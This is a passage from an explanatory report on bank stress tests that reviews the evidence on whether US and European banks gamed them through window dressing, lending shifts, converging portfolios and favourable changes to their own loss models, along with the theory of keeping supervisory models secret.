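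To profit from the test, a bank also has to guess which loans will have the higher projected losses next time. Past results would have helped more with some loans than others, judging by the average loss rates in Glasserman and Tangirala's data. Credit cards had the highest rate in all three later tests (17.7%, 17.2% and 15.6%), so a bank could be fairly confident that more card lending would mean higher projected losses. First mortgages and commercial property loans had similar rates in 2012, at 6.3% and 6.5%, but by 2014 the rates were 4.6% and 9.5%. A bank that treated the two as interchangeable based on the 2012 results would have been wrong. The gap had already reached 2.6 points in 2013, however, so a bank that used that year's results would have guessed correctly for 2014. These averages are only a rough guide to what a bank would have gained by switching, because they reflect changes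 in the banks' loans as well as in the scenarios and models.

Later research also suggests that results can be predictable without knowledge of the test. Jondeau and Khalilzadeh (2022) estimated how much banks would lose in a market downturn in *Predicting the stressed expected loss of large US banks*. They found that their estimates predicted the capital losses that the banks themselves projected in the severely adverse scenario.

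Jondeau and Khalilzadeh explain how the measure works in an earlier working paper, *Measuring the Capital Shortfall of Large U.S. Banks*. They sort a bank's loans and securities into four groups, by whether the money went to governments, property, companies or households. They assume that each group gains or loses value in line with a market index, and simulate many possible downturns. Whenever a bank's assets fall below what it owes, they calculate how far short it would be of repaying its deposits and short-term debt, then average these shortfalls.

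This calculation uses only public data and none of the Federal Reserve's equations. If such a crude description of a bank's assets helps to predict its stress test losses, those losses must depend partly on the basic kinds of lending it does, as they should in a sound test. The 2022 result concerns the banks' own projections and not the Federal Reserve's, so it can't show whether the official results reflect real risk equally well. Glasserman and Tangirala do cite a model that Hirtle and three colleagues built on public data, and its forecasts were significantly correlated with the official results.

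### Bernanke's warning about a model monoculture

Bernanke defended the secrecy of the Federal Reserve's models in his April 2013 speech. He worried mainly that banks would copy the models, rather than that they would rearrange their balance sheets. Bankers had complained that the models were a "black box" that made the test's findings hard to anticipate. He agreed that bankers should understand the models in general terms and have confidence in them. But he argued that with more disclosure, banks might see less reason to maintain their own risk models and simply adopt the Federal Reserve's, which would make the test easier to pass. Because every model has blind spots, this could create a "model monoculture" in which one mistake affects all the banks.

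Banks can end up with the same unexpected losses without any of them trying to game the test. Suppose ten banks each have their own model, and the Federal Reserve's model predicts 4% losses on a type of loan that would really lose 10%. Some of the banks' models will probably underestimate the losses too, but others will overestimate them, and those banks will make fewer of these loans. If all ten banks adopt the Federal Reserve's model instead, they all overestimate how profitable the loans are, and no bank's risk department objects. The banks then suffer the losses in the same recession, when they are least able to help each other by buying assets or taking over failing rivals.

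Supervisors would also lose a way to find mistakes if banks copied the Federal Reserve's model. From 2013, banks had to publish their own loss projections for the Fed's scenario, so anyone could compare them with the Fed's projections. A large difference might mean that a bank was too optimistic or that supervisors had missed something. Copying the model would remove the difference without making either estimate more accurate.

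Bernanke presented this as a reasonable worry and gave no example of a bank that had abandoned its own model. The incentive to copy doesn't depend entirely on disclosure. A bank can compare its projections with the official results each summer and adjust its model until the two agree, without seeing the Federal Reserve's equations. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the tests were already suppressing diversity in banks' risk management and exposing the whole system to weaknesses in the Federal Reserve's models. It called for Congress to ban regulators from modelling risk and to set a simple, conservative capital requirement instead.

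Publishing the equations would still make copying the official model much easier and more exact. A bank that sees only the results has to guess why the official loss on its mortgages is higher than its own estimate, and it may end up with a different model that happens to give a similar total. With the full equations, it could reproduce the official calculation loan by loan, including its errors.

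## Evidence on how tested banks adjusted their balance sheets

Economists could not tell from the early test results whether banks were gaming the test, so they examined the banks' balance sheets. In the United States, they found that tested banks, especially those with poor results, cut back on loans with high projected losses, and that the largest banks' loan portfolios became more similar. The most direct evidence of window dressing comes from Europe.

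Most of the studies measure how tested banks changed after the tests began, then subtract the change at similar untested banks. If tested banks raise their capital ratios by 3 percentage points and untested banks raise theirs by 1 point, this method attributes the other 2 points to the tests. It assumes that without the tests, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

That assumption is doubtful in the United States. The tests applied to banks with more than $50bn of assets, so a bank just below the threshold had reason to prepare for them. Clark and García (2020), in *Stress Tests & The Hawthorne Effect in Banking*, studied banks around the threshold from 2010 to 2016 and found that untested banks reacted too, raising their capital and risk ratios by up to 60%. If the untested banks in the example raised their capital because of the tests, the true effect at tested banks is 3 points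 and the comparison understates it by a third.

### Changes that reverse after the test

When the invented bank moves $20bn from A to B for one week around 31 December, its buffer falls as much as if the change were permanent. But even if the models are right, the move saves $0.8bn only if a recession begins that week. Averaged over the year, the expected saving is about $15m.

A lasting cut in risky lending is much weaker evidence of gaming than a cut the bank reverses in January. The bank may make a lasting cut because its customers want to borrow less or because the test alerted its managers to a real danger, but neither reason explains a reversal.

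Reversals can also have ordinary causes. Credit card balances, for example, rise before Christmas and fall afterwards. The largest banks have another reason to shrink in December, because the international score used to identify systemically important banks relies heavily on year-end figures. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* is one study of how banks respond to that score. A change in the stress test's jump-off date would help to separate these explanations, because only window dressing for the test should move with the date.

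Cornett, Minnick and colleagues (2020), in *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests*, compared the capital and performance of tested and untested American banks in the quarter when a test starts and afterwards. An earlier version of their study found that tested banks lowered their dividends significantly more than untested banks, according to Sahin (2020). Money a bank keeps is real capital, so lower dividends alone are not gaming, but they would be window dressing if the bank made up the missing payments after the measurement date. The Federal Reserve could object to a tested bank's planned payouts in its annual capital review, so some of the difference may reflect direct pressure from supervisors.

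Banks had more reason to temporarily inflate their capital ratios in the years these studies cover than they do now. Before 2020, the Federal Reserve compared a bank's lowest projected ratio with a fixed minimum. An extra percentage point of capital at the start of the test, even if the bank held it only briefly, raised the lowest ratio by a point. The current buffer depends on how far the ratio falls from its starting level to its lowest, which an extra point at the start doesn't change.

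But under the old system, a bank that fell short could also reduce its planned payouts after seeing the result, so it had less to gain from window dressing its loans in advance. *Transparency and Model Evolution in Stress Testing* (Flannery, 2019) reports that six of the 35 tested banks reduced their planned payouts this way in 2018 and two of 18 did in 2019, with no apparent penalty.

The European evidence is more consistent with window dressing. *Gaming the test*, by Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj, published by the European Central Bank in August 2025, uses confidential data from the 2021 and 2023 EU-wide tests to compare tested banks with similar untested banks before and after each test. It concludes that banks window-dressed their capital ratios in anticipation of the tests. In slides from June 2025, Barbieri, Cuzzola and Hałaj (2025) reported that the window dressing was most marked at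 banks that later scored badly. According to Central Banking's *ECB study finds banks window-dressing before stress tests*, these lower-ranked banks shifted risky assets ahead of the tests.

This pattern fits deliberate gaming better than a general improvement in banks' finances, because weak banks have the most to gain from looking stronger. But supervisors may have been pressing the weakest banks to strengthen themselves anyway. This is hard to rule out from the comparison, because supervisors choose which banks to test and may watch those banks more closely in other ways.

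An earlier European case fits the definition of gaming even better, although it involved a capital requirement rather than a stress test. In 2011 the European Banking Authority told a group of large banks to raise their capital ratios. In *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2020) found that these banks used their discretion in calculating regulatory capital to report higher ratios. Their book equity, the shareholders' money shown in their accounts, did not rise to match, and their risk did not fall.

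### Less lending where projected losses are high

Banks mainly change their loan books through new lending. Bräuning and Fillat (2020), in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending*, examined this using confidential records that tested banks file for the stress test, which cover nearly all of their individual business loans of $1m or more.

The two economists, who work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, first estimated how much a borrower's industry, region and credit rating added to a bank's projected losses. They then compared different banks' lending to the same company. A company that needed less money should have borrowed less from all its banks, so if it borrowed less only from a bank with a poor test result, that bank had probably decided to lend less.

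Bräuning and Fillat found that banks with poor stress test results cut lending relative to other tested banks, mainly in the kinds of loan that added most to projected losses. The published version, *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (2025), reports that the same shift appears among assets with identical effects on ordinary capital requirements. This makes it more likely that banks were responding to the stress test and not just to the risk weights in other rules. The data end in 2016 because new international capital standards, known as Basel III, would have made the test's effect harder to isolate (Bräuning and Fillat, 2021, *How Regulatory Stress Tests Affect Bank Lending*).

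The weakest step is treating a poor result as an outside shock to a bank. Projected losses partly reflect risks that banks chose to take for reasons unrelated to the test, as Xudong An points out in *Bank Stress Test Results and Their Impact on Consumer Credit Markets*. A bank that expanded too fast into risky lending might get a poor result in June and cut that lending by December because its own managers had become worried. Comparing loans to the same company controls for changes in the company's demand for loans, but not for a bank's own reasons to lend less.

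Even if the test caused the retreat, it may have worked as intended. Bräuning and Fillat call the cut in these loans a desirable policy outcome. The case that banks reduced their risk is stronger because those with poor results did not increase their lending in categories that do well in the test. If the invented bank cuts $20bn of A and does not replace it, its losses in a recession fall regardless of how risky B really is.

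That does not entirely rule out gaming, because capital ratios depend on the mix of loans as well as the amount. The cut raises B's share of the loans from half to 62.5%. If the models understate B's losses, the understatement is now larger relative to the bank's size. Measuring this effect would require knowing which of the remaining loans are riskier than the models assume, which the study does not examine.

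A cluster of loans just on the favourable side of a regulatory threshold would show intent to game the rules much more clearly than a broad retreat from loans with high projected losses. Flannery gives an example from ordinary capital regulation, where banks initially needed no capital against promises to lend that lasted less than a year, so they granted many 364-day credit lines. Shortening a credit line by a day hardly makes the borrower less risky.

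Lending can also shift after a stress test that doesn't affect capital requirements, such as the European Central Bank's 2022 climate stress test. The ECB published no results for individual banks, yet Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco found in *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests* that participating banks lent significantly less to industries with high greenhouse gas emissions than other banks did. The participating banks may have learned something about their risks or expected stricter rules later.

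### What happened to the borrowers

Less lending by tested banks can harm companies even when it makes the banks safer. Bräuning and Fillat found that companies that depended on banks with poor test results could not replace the lost credit with loans from other banks or money from investors, and so cut investment. Investment growth fell by 14 percentage points more at companies that borrowed only from such banks than at comparable companies that borrowed from none of them. This side effect of the test would harm borrowers just as much if every projected loss were accurate.

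Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018), in *Lending implications of U.S. bank stress tests*, also found that tested banks reduced credit. Flannery's summary lists declines in total loans, commercial property loans, credit card loans and new small business loans. Tested banks also gave borrowers of relatively large business loans worse interest rates, loan sizes and repayment periods. Business activity later fell in the affected counties.

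A higher cost of funding could explain all of this. If a bank must finance more of each loan with shareholders' money, which is usually more expensive than deposits, it may charge more or lend less. Flannery notes that the study gives no information on whether the Federal Reserve's loss estimates changed the mix of loans. Without that information, a general cut in lending is not evidence that banks shifted their risks to assets for which the models underestimated losses.

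Cortés and colleagues' 2020 study of small business lending found that cutbacks by tested banks did much less damage. In the 2018 version that Flannery describes, tested banks cut small business lending most in counties where they had no branches. Where they had branches, they raised interest rates instead. Smaller banks made more loans in places that had relied on tested banks, so the tests did not appear to reduce small business lending overall. The Cleveland Fed's *Have Stress Tests Impacted Small-Business Lending* also found that the most affected banks cut back while total credit to small businesses held up.

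If smaller banks took over the lending, comparing tested with untested banks exaggerates the effect of the tests. When a tested bank cuts its lending by $10m and a local bank lends an extra $10m, the gap between them widens by $20m, even though total lending is unchanged. This bias is the opposite of the one Clark and García found. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether untested banks imitated the tested ones or took their customers.

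The two Boston economists studied different borrowers from those in the study by Cortés and colleagues, which may explain why only one group of borrowers found replacement credit. The confidential loan records leave out many small loans, which a local bank can easily replace. A company with a larger loan may need a lender that already knows its business, and that relationship takes years to build.

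Covas argued in 2018 that the test was too harsh on small business loans and that tested banks therefore held fewer of them than they should. If he is right, part of the reduction in these loans counts as gaming, because it improves a bank's test result by more than it reduces the bank's risk. The better remedy would then be to correct the test's loss estimates, because discouraging banks from responding to the test would also discourage useful cuts in risk.

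Some studies found no evidence that banks changed their lending. Bassett and Berrospide compared the Federal Reserve's projections of banks' capital in tests from 2013 to 2016 with projections from the banks' own models. They found no sign that lower projections from the Federal Reserve constrained loan growth or led banks to tighten lending standards. Flannery and colleagues had found no link between the gap in projections and loan growth in data from 2013 to 2015.

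These null results don't necessarily conflict with the loan-level evidence. A bank may project the same heavy losses as the Federal Reserve, leaving no gap between the two projections, and still make fewer risky loans. Data on broad loan categories can also miss a bank's response. If a bank lends $1bn less to oil companies and $1bn more to hospitals, its total business lending doesn't change, though its projected losses may change a lot.

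There is also evidence that banks responded by raising real capital. Shahhosseini, in *Capital Requirements and Banks' Behavior*, found that tested banks met higher ratios by issuing shares, which expanded their assets and reduced their debts. New shares give a bank more money to absorb losses, including losses the test doesn't cover. She also found that tested banks increased their lending, whereas Acharya and colleagues reported a decline.

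Banks with large trading operations arguably had the best opportunities for gaming. *Bank Stress Testing* found that their capital ratios rose relative to those of other banks as the tests became established. They also submitted more conservative capital plans but still failed more often. The study concluded that the tests had forced an important group of banks to recapitalise. It found no evidence that lobbying or connections with regulators led to more lenient treatment in the quantitative part of the test. If these banks had been very good at gaming the test, they would probably have failed less often, though gaming might have kept some of them from doing even worse.

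### Safer banks with similar portfolios

Even if each bank really reduces its risk, the banking system can become more vulnerable if banks' loans become more alike. Bräuning and Fillat compared banks' business loans by credit rating, industry, region and time to repayment. For each pair of banks, they calculated the distance between the shares of lending in each category. If one bank has 80% of its loans in category A and 20% in category B, and another has 40% and 60%, the simplest measure of distance is 40 + 40 = 80 percentage points. If the first bank moves to 60% and 40%, the distance halves to 40 points.

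From 2011 to 2016, the average similarity of tested banks' portfolios rose by more than 5%, while that of large untested banks barely changed. Banks with poor results started out with unusual portfolios and then moved towards the portfolios of banks with good results. The second finding matters because banks don't necessarily become more alike when they move in the same direction. If both banks in the example shifted 20% of their loans from A to B, they would still be 80 points apart.

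The economists' model shows why a common test can have this effect. For a portfolio with amounts *a* in different types of asset, it takes a simple form:

*Capital after stress = starting capital + the sum of (each amount a × the supervisor's projected return on it)*

In the earlier example, the projected returns on A and B are −8% and −4%, ignoring other revenue, so moving $1bn from A to B adds $40m to capital after stress. The gain is the same for every bank, including one that is unusually good at choosing type A borrowers and actually loses only 3% on them. Each bank has a reason to hold less A if missing its target for capital after stress would harm it. When banks start out different enough and expect the same projections from the supervisor's model, their portfolios converge without coordination.

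In this model, banks learn nothing new about the true risk of their loans and adjust their balance sheets only to get better test results. The model therefore predicts the same convergence whether or not the supervisor's projections are accurate, so the observed convergence can't be used to judge their accuracy.

The danger comes from banks failing together. For example, two banks might each be able to absorb losses of 9% of their loans. In a given year, mortgages have a 4% chance of losing 15%, a 10% chance of losing 5%, and otherwise lose nothing. Business loans have the same chances, independently of mortgages. One bank could hold only mortgages and the other only business loans, or each could split its loans equally between the two.

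| | One type of loan each | Half of each type |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 4% | 0.96% |
| Chance that at least one bank fails | 7.84% | 0.96% |
| Chance that both fail | 0.16% | 0.96% |

Diversifying makes each bank about four times less likely to fail, but makes it six times more likely that both fail in the same year. If one type of loan loses 15% and the other loses 5%, the diversified banks each lose 10% and both fail, whereas one would have survived with separate portfolios. Whether the system is better off depends on how much worse it is for both banks to fail together than in different years.

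That resembles what Bräuning and Fillat found in the United States. Individual banks spread their loans more widely across industries and regions, but they did so in similar ways, so the system's combined portfolio became more concentrated. In the 2025 version of their paper, they add that banks' contributions to systemic risk increased. Individual banks can therefore become safer while the system becomes riskier, even if no bank games the tests.

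Gaming would make this problem worse, because banks would converge on the loans whose risks are most understated. *United They Fall* points out that every bank has an incentive to perform well in a scenario that is set in advance and is the same for all of them. Flannery sees a precedent in the years before 2008, when capital rules gave mortgage securities with the top credit rating a very low risk weight. He thinks this almost certainly influenced how many of these securities banks held. When investors began to doubt the securities, the whole banking system was exposed.

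In Europe, by contrast, Barbieri and colleagues found that banks' portfolios became less similar around the 2021 and 2023 tests. The results may differ partly because they studied changes around particular tests, whereas the American study covered the five years after annual tests began. European banks also produce their test results with their own models, so they have less reason to move towards a single set of loss estimates.

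Some American banks, however, may not have become more diversified. *Suzanne Steele Authors Article on Stress Testing and Bank Business Patterns*, from the consultancy Brattle, describes a study that compared banks on either side of the size thresholds. Tested banks moved out of higher-risk assets, which made their lending more concentrated. The researchers interpreted this as a real reduction in risk-taking. Such a comparison is most informative about banks near the threshold, so the result does not necessarily contradict a finding about the very largest banks.

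### Positions that only supervisors can see

The lending studies leave out many of the risks at the banks with the largest trading books. In the 2018 severely adverse scenario, loan losses made up 72% of projected losses across all tested banks. At the largest banks, which also faced the market and counterparty shocks, they made up only 45%, according to Flannery.

The changing as-of date makes it hard for banks to window-dress their trading positions. Banks learned only in March 2019 that the date for that year's test was 5 November 2018. A bank that wanted to look safer on that date would have had to reduce its exposure for months, and much of that reduction would have been genuine.

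A bank could still game the test with a hedge that it never reverses. Suppose it owns $10bn of shares and expects the test to assume a 50% fall in their price. It buys a contract that pays $5bn if the price falls by at least 45%. The payment covers the entire projected loss, but if the price actually falls by 40%, the bank loses $4bn and the contract pays nothing. The bank would have to guess the shocks correctly, since the Federal Reserve does not reveal them before the as-of date. According to Flannery, the economist Dwight Jaffee argued in 2003 that hedging had let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac pass their published test while they took on other kinds of interest rate risk.

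An outside researcher would struggle to spot such a hedge. The published results include the effect of the market shock on each bank, but not the individual positions behind it. Banks report these positions to the Federal Reserve as sensitivities to separate price changes, about 24,000 of them in the 2015 test. To detect the hedge, someone would have to apply slightly different shocks to the same positions. If the bank's losses jumped when the assumed fall in share prices changed from 50% to 40%, its protection would be too closely tailored to the test.

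Public accounts are similarly limited as a way to detect window dressing. They usually give balances at the end of each quarter, so a temporary reduction made only in December would appear as a dip between September and March. If a bank made the same reduction at the end of every quarter, the published figures would show no dip.

Even the confidential loan records have limits. If a bank replaced safe borrowers with riskier ones that had the same industry, region and credit rating, its measured similarity to other banks would not change. The only sign might be higher interest rates on its new loans.

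## How banks adjusted their own models in European and American tests

European banks produce their own loss estimates for stress tests, and the authorities publish many of them in detail. Economists have searched these figures for favourable modelling, which improves a bank's result without changing its loans. They found that banks' models tended to change in ways that offset a harsher scenario. But a few banks got most of the gains, and some of the pattern may come from the economists' method.

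### Who runs the models

The European Banking Authority coordinates the EU-wide test and sets its rules. Each bank receives the same baseline and adverse scenarios. It then uses its own models to project its losses and capital over three years, assuming a constant balance sheet.

Supervisors then challenge the projections. In the euro area, the ECB does this for the large banks it supervises directly. In 2016, it received their first submissions in April and reviewed them in three cycles that ended in late July, as Kok, Müller and colleagues (2021) explain in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test*. After the first cycle, each bank received a list of "flags" showing where its projections differed materially from those of the ECB's models or of similar banks. The bank could accept the ECB's view or defend its own with evidence, but if the ECB remained unconvinced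 in the last cycle, the bank had to accept the ECB's view. The ECB also drew on supervisors' first-hand knowledge of individual banks, according to *Macroprudential policy analysis and tools* by Mirza and Żochowski (2017).

European banks have a financial interest in the results, though the link to capital is looser than in the United States. In the 2014 test, a bank whose ratio fell below a set threshold had to raise capital. The 2016 test had no pass mark, and supervisors used the projected fall in a bank's CET1 ratio as one of several inputs when deciding how much extra capital they expected it to hold.

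American supervisors avoid using banks' own models and estimates as far as they can, according to the Federal Reserve's *Stress Testing Policy Statement* (2019). Several commenters wanted the Federal Reserve to rely more on banks' models and tailor the test to each bank.

Kok, Müller and Pancaro (2019), in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny on banks' risk-taking*, give the case for the European approach. A bank's own models can capture features of its business that a common model misses, and having to build them may improve its risk management. They concede that using their own models also gives banks plenty of room to understate their vulnerabilities.

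### Recovering a bank's model from its projected losses

European banks do not publish their loss models, so Niepmann and Stebunovs, two Federal Reserve economists, estimated them in *Modeling Your Stress Away* (2018; journal version 2024). They studied 50 banks that took part in both the 2014 and 2016 tests. They took their method from *Backtesting European Stress Tests* (Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, 2017), which used scenarios and projected losses to estimate how exposed each bank was to the economy.

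The published figures give the share of its loans that each bank expected to lose, by country, scenario and year, with separate figures for households and companies. The economists estimated an equation that linked these loss rates to the scenario:

*log (loss rate / (1 − loss rate)) = bank's level + bank's sensitivity × country factor*

The country factor is a weighted sum of GDP growth, unemployment and inflation. The weights differ between countries but are the same for all banks lending in a given country. A bank has a high level if it projects large losses regardless of the economy, and a high sensitivity if its projected losses rise steeply in a recession. With the average weight from the 2014 test, a one-point rise in unemployment raises a 2% loss rate to about 2.3% at a bank with a sensitivity of 1, and to about 2.1% at one with a sensitivity of 0.5. The equations explained between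 58% and 70% of the variation in projected loss rates.

With separate equations for each test, the economists could calculate what the banks would have projected if they had used their 2014 models in 2016, or the reverse. These are the total credit losses in the adverse scenarios:

| | With the 2014 models | With the 2016 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 scenario and loans | €254bn | €387bn |
| 2016 scenario and loans | €237bn | €179bn |

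In both tests, the models that banks used gave lower losses than the other year's models would have. On these figures, the banks' losses in the 2016 test would have been 33% higher if they had kept their 2014 models. The economists' later summary, *How EU banks modelled their stress away in the 2016 EBA stress tests* (2018), gives a figure of around 28%.

Changes in the banks' loans explain only part of the drop from €254bn to €179bn. With the 2014 models, switching to the 2016 loans cuts losses by €17bn, and then switching to the 2016 scenario hardly changes them. The new models account for the other €58bn. Yet in the 2014 test, the 2016 models would have produced losses more than 50% higher than those from the models used at the time. The new models reduced losses under the 2016 scenario in particular, as one would expect if banks had fitted them to the test.

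### Which banks gained most

If banks adjusted their models to get better results, those whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario should have adjusted them most. For each bank, Niepmann and Stebunovs calculated how much the new scenario would have changed its losses under the 2014 model, and how much the switch to the 2016 model then changed them. The two changes were strongly related. If the scenario would have raised one bank's losses by 10% more than another's, the first bank's model changes typically cut its losses by about 13% more.

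Changes in the riskiness of banks' loans don't seem to explain this. The economists controlled for them using risk-weight density, the ratio of risk-weighted to total exposures, while keeping the mix of countries and loan types fixed. Changes in the loans explained about 15% of the variation in model changes, and adding the effect of the scenario raised the share to 36%. The control is imperfect because many banks also calculate risk weights with their own models. If a bank was too optimistic in both calculations, its loans would appear to have become safer and the study would miss some of its gaming.

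The figures for individual countries also support this. The link between scenario and model changes was stronger for countries that made up a larger share of a bank's lending, where an adjustment does most to reduce total projected losses. The link also seemed stronger when the scenario would have raised losses than when it would have lowered them, though the evidence for this was weaker.

After allowing for changes in risk, the new models reduced losses by an average of 1.7% of a bank's CET1 capital, but by an average of 15% for the ten banks that gained most. For the invented bank with $12bn of capital, a 15% gain would add $1.8bn to its capital after stress, ignoring tax, and raise its lowest CET1 ratio by 1.8 points. If both figures are simple averages, model changes at the other 40 banks must have increased their losses by an average of about 1.6% of capital. So the study suggests that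 a minority of banks greatly reduced their losses by changing their models, not that European banks in general did.

Banks that relied more on the internal ratings-based approach tended to gain more. These banks use their own models to estimate default rates and losses when calculating their ordinary capital requirements. Other banks use outside credit ratings, which leave less room for judgement. Banks with more realistic 2014 models also gained more, perhaps because supervisors were less suspicious of them. But neither characteristic reliably predicted model changes once the economists accounted for the scenario. The new scenario raised losses most at these banks, so they may have had the most reason to adjust their models.

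### Did the models simply get better?

Banks had legitimate reasons to change their models between 2014 and 2016. They had two more years of data, and supervisors had challenged their earlier projections. If the changes were improvements, the new models should predict losses better than the old ones.

Niepmann and Stebunovs put the actual growth, unemployment and inflation of 2013 to 2016 into the 2014 and 2016 models and compared the results with banks' loan loss reserves as a share of their loans. The 2014 models explained 48% of the variation in reserves and the 2016 models 50%, though the newer models were slightly worse at ranking the observations. Models tended to improve at banks with thin capital buffers and get worse at stronger banks, possibly because supervisors paid more attention to the weaker ones. Better methods may therefore explain some of the changes at weaker banks, but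 they explain the overall pattern poorly. The comparison is inconclusive because in most countries those years were much milder than the adverse scenario.

The method may also produce some of the pattern. Each country's weights come from only two scenarios of three years each, so they may be badly wrong for a different scenario. Such errors don't cancel out, because doubling a 2% loss rate adds two percentage points while halving it removes only one. Applying one year's models to the other year's test would therefore tend to overstate losses even if no bank had changed its model.

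The comparison between banks has a related problem. If the estimated 2014 model overstates the loss in the 2016 scenario, the scenario looks harsher than it was and the switch to the 2016 model looks more favourable. This error alone could make harsher scenarios appear linked to more favourable model changes. The paper's appendix includes a version that avoids this problem by measuring the model changes on the 2014 test instead. The link is somewhat weaker there but still statistically significant, so the error is unlikely to explain all of it.

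Kok (2018), in *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away*, raised another innocent explanation. Projected default rates depend on their starting point. If a bank's defaults fell between the two tests, it could honestly project lower losses in 2016 with the same model, but this might appear as a model change in the economists' equation. The change would lower the level of the bank's projected losses but not necessarily their sensitivity to the economy. Kok, who worked on stress testing at the ECB, therefore looked only at changes in sensitivity, where he expected strategic adjustments to appear. The link between how hard the scenario hit a bank and how its model changed was weaker, and it depended on which economic variables he used. With five other sets of variables, which included property prices or bond yields, he found no significant sign of gaming. In two of the five, banks hit harder by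 the scenario had model changes that raised their projected losses.

Kok reproduced the original result with data on 85 euro-area banks. He also checked whether supervisors might have caused it. Supervisors correct the projections before publication, and they could have smoothed the losses by pushing unusual figures back towards those of the previous test. So he repeated the analysis on the banks' first, uncorrected submissions. The link was significant in two of four versions, and in those two it was stronger than in the final results, which suggests that it began with the banks.

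Kok's results for the next pair of tests, in 2016 and 2018, were less clear. He found a significant link in one of two versions, but model changes raised projected losses on average. A new accounting standard that took effect between the tests may explain the increase, since it requires banks to set aside more money for expected losses. Kok sympathised with the conclusion that banks had behaved strategically but doubted that the study could support strong claims.

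Investors' reactions give the gaming explanation some further support. In the two days after the 2016 results came out, share prices rose more at banks whose model changes had cut their losses more. The cost of insuring against default also rose more at these banks, especially those with thin capital buffers. If investors had thought the banks' loans were safer, this insurance should have become cheaper. Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that investors instead expected lower capital requirements and larger payouts, which are good for shareholders and bad for the banks' lenders. The evidence is weak, though, because the share price result comes from 32 banks and the insurance result is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

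The evidence fits strategic adjustment at some banks better than a general improvement in modelling. However, lower starting default rates may explain part of the effect, and the 28% or 33% figure depends heavily on a simple reconstruction of models that only the banks and their supervisors have seen.

### What supervisors' challenges achieved

Optimistic first submissions matter less if supervisors correct them. The best evidence on the ECB's reviews concerns how much risk banks took afterwards. Kok and colleagues compared 63 banks that took part in the 2016 test with 69 that did not, and found that risk-weight density fell by 4.2 percentage points more at the tested banks between 2015 and 2017.

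A bank could produce such a fall by recalculating its risk weights more favourably. But Kok and colleagues reported in 2019 that density also fell for exposures under the standardised approach, which does not use banks' own models. They also found that tested banks with more flags than the median reduced their density by 5.6 points more than the other tested banks. Banks that still had flags in the third cycle reduced it by 2.5 points more than those with none left. The heavily flagged banks had not been riskier beforehand.

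The amount of capital at stake in the flags made no difference. The later study also did not find larger reductions at banks that received higher capital requirements or had their results published. It therefore attributes at least part of the reduction to the scrutiny itself, which may have helped banks notice risks they had overlooked or given their risk managers more influence.

The tested banks were much larger than the untested ones, however, with average assets of €287bn compared with €8.8bn. The main result holds when the economists compare banks of more similar size, but the ECB directly supervises the larger banks all year round, so it is hard to be sure that the stress test caused the change.

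This evidence doesn't show how much optimism the reviews removed from the projections, but the link was weaker in the final results than in some versions of the first submissions, which suggests that they removed some. In January 2025, the ECB said that banks' projections had not always been prudent in earlier tests and that it was looking more closely at those that fell short. It also uses its own models to examine risks outside the common scenario. Its vice-president, Luis de Guindos, reported in *Stress testing at the ECB* (2025) that European banks had come through that year's test well but had some vulnerabilities to risks outside it.

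### Underreported risk in ordinary capital rules

Banks have a similar incentive when they use their own models to calculate everyday capital requirements. Evidence from those rules has the advantage that researchers can compare banks' estimates with what later happened to the loans, although it is not evidence about stress tests.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks' internal risk models in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016). As Niepmann and Stebunovs summarise it, the banks' internal estimates of default rates were below the actual rates. Loans made under the model-based approach had significantly lower risk weights than other loans, so banks held less capital against them, yet they defaulted more often and lost more money. The banks that adopted the approach were mainly large, and they expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that kept the old rules.

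Measuring risk more accurately could lower the risk weights on some loans, but those loans should then default less often. In Germany, the loans with lower weights defaulted more often. An unlucky period for borrowers might explain why banks underestimated defaults in general, but not why defaults were higher among the loans with lower weights.

American banks appear to have responded to the same incentive. Plosser and Santos (2014) studied corporate loans shared among several lenders and found that banks with little capital biased their risk estimates downwards. These banks gain most from a lower capital requirement.

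### American banks' own projections

In the stress tests, by contrast, American banks often projected worse results than their regulator did. *Fed's versus banks' own models in stress testing* (Covas, 2017) compared five years of banks' projections with the Federal Reserve's projections for the same banks. On average, the banks projected lower pre-tax income, mainly because they expected less revenue in a recession. Covas wrote for The Clearing House, an association owned by large banks that had an interest in showing that their models were prudent.

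Lower income does not necessarily mean a lower capital ratio, because the two sides also made different assumptions about balance sheets. At the time, the Federal Reserve assumed that banks' loans and risk-weighted assets would grow during the recession. Suppose the Federal Reserve and the invented bank projected the same losses and revenue, leaving $9bn of capital after stress. If the bank assumed that its risk-weighted assets would stay at $100bn, it would report a ratio of 9%. If the Federal Reserve assumed that they would grow by 5%, it would report 8.6%, and the bank would look more optimistic.

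According to Niepmann and Stebunovs' account of the same research, the disagreements persisted from year to year and were only partly predictable. This is evidence against the idea that banks had simply copied the Federal Reserve's models, as Bernanke feared they might if they knew more about those models.

The banks' pessimism doesn't show that they would resist understating their losses if doing so helped them. The Federal Reserve used their projections largely to judge how well they managed risk, and used its own models to produce the public figures on whether they had enough capital. Projecting small losses could not lower a bank's official estimate, and it risked making the bank look careless to its supervisors. Covas argued that letting banks use their own models to determine payouts would make capital planning less uncertain and credit more available. The change would also give American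 banks much the same incentive European banks already have to understate losses.

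## 2016–2019: the theory of model secrecy and the Federal Reserve's partial disclosure

Research on past stress tests can show how banks behaved while the Federal Reserve kept its models secret, but not what they would have done if they had seen the models. In 2017, as the Federal Reserve was deciding how much to publish, the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams argued from theory that banks will game a model they can see, but that a secret model can deter them from making loans that would benefit society. In 2019 the Federal Reserve decided to publish part of its models.

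### What the bank and the regulator know

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) models a stress test with one bank, one regulator and one investment. The bank can buy a safe asset or a risky one, and it knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The regulator has only its stress test model's estimate of that value. The estimate may be wrong, but it is more likely to be high if the asset would keep its value well in a crisis.

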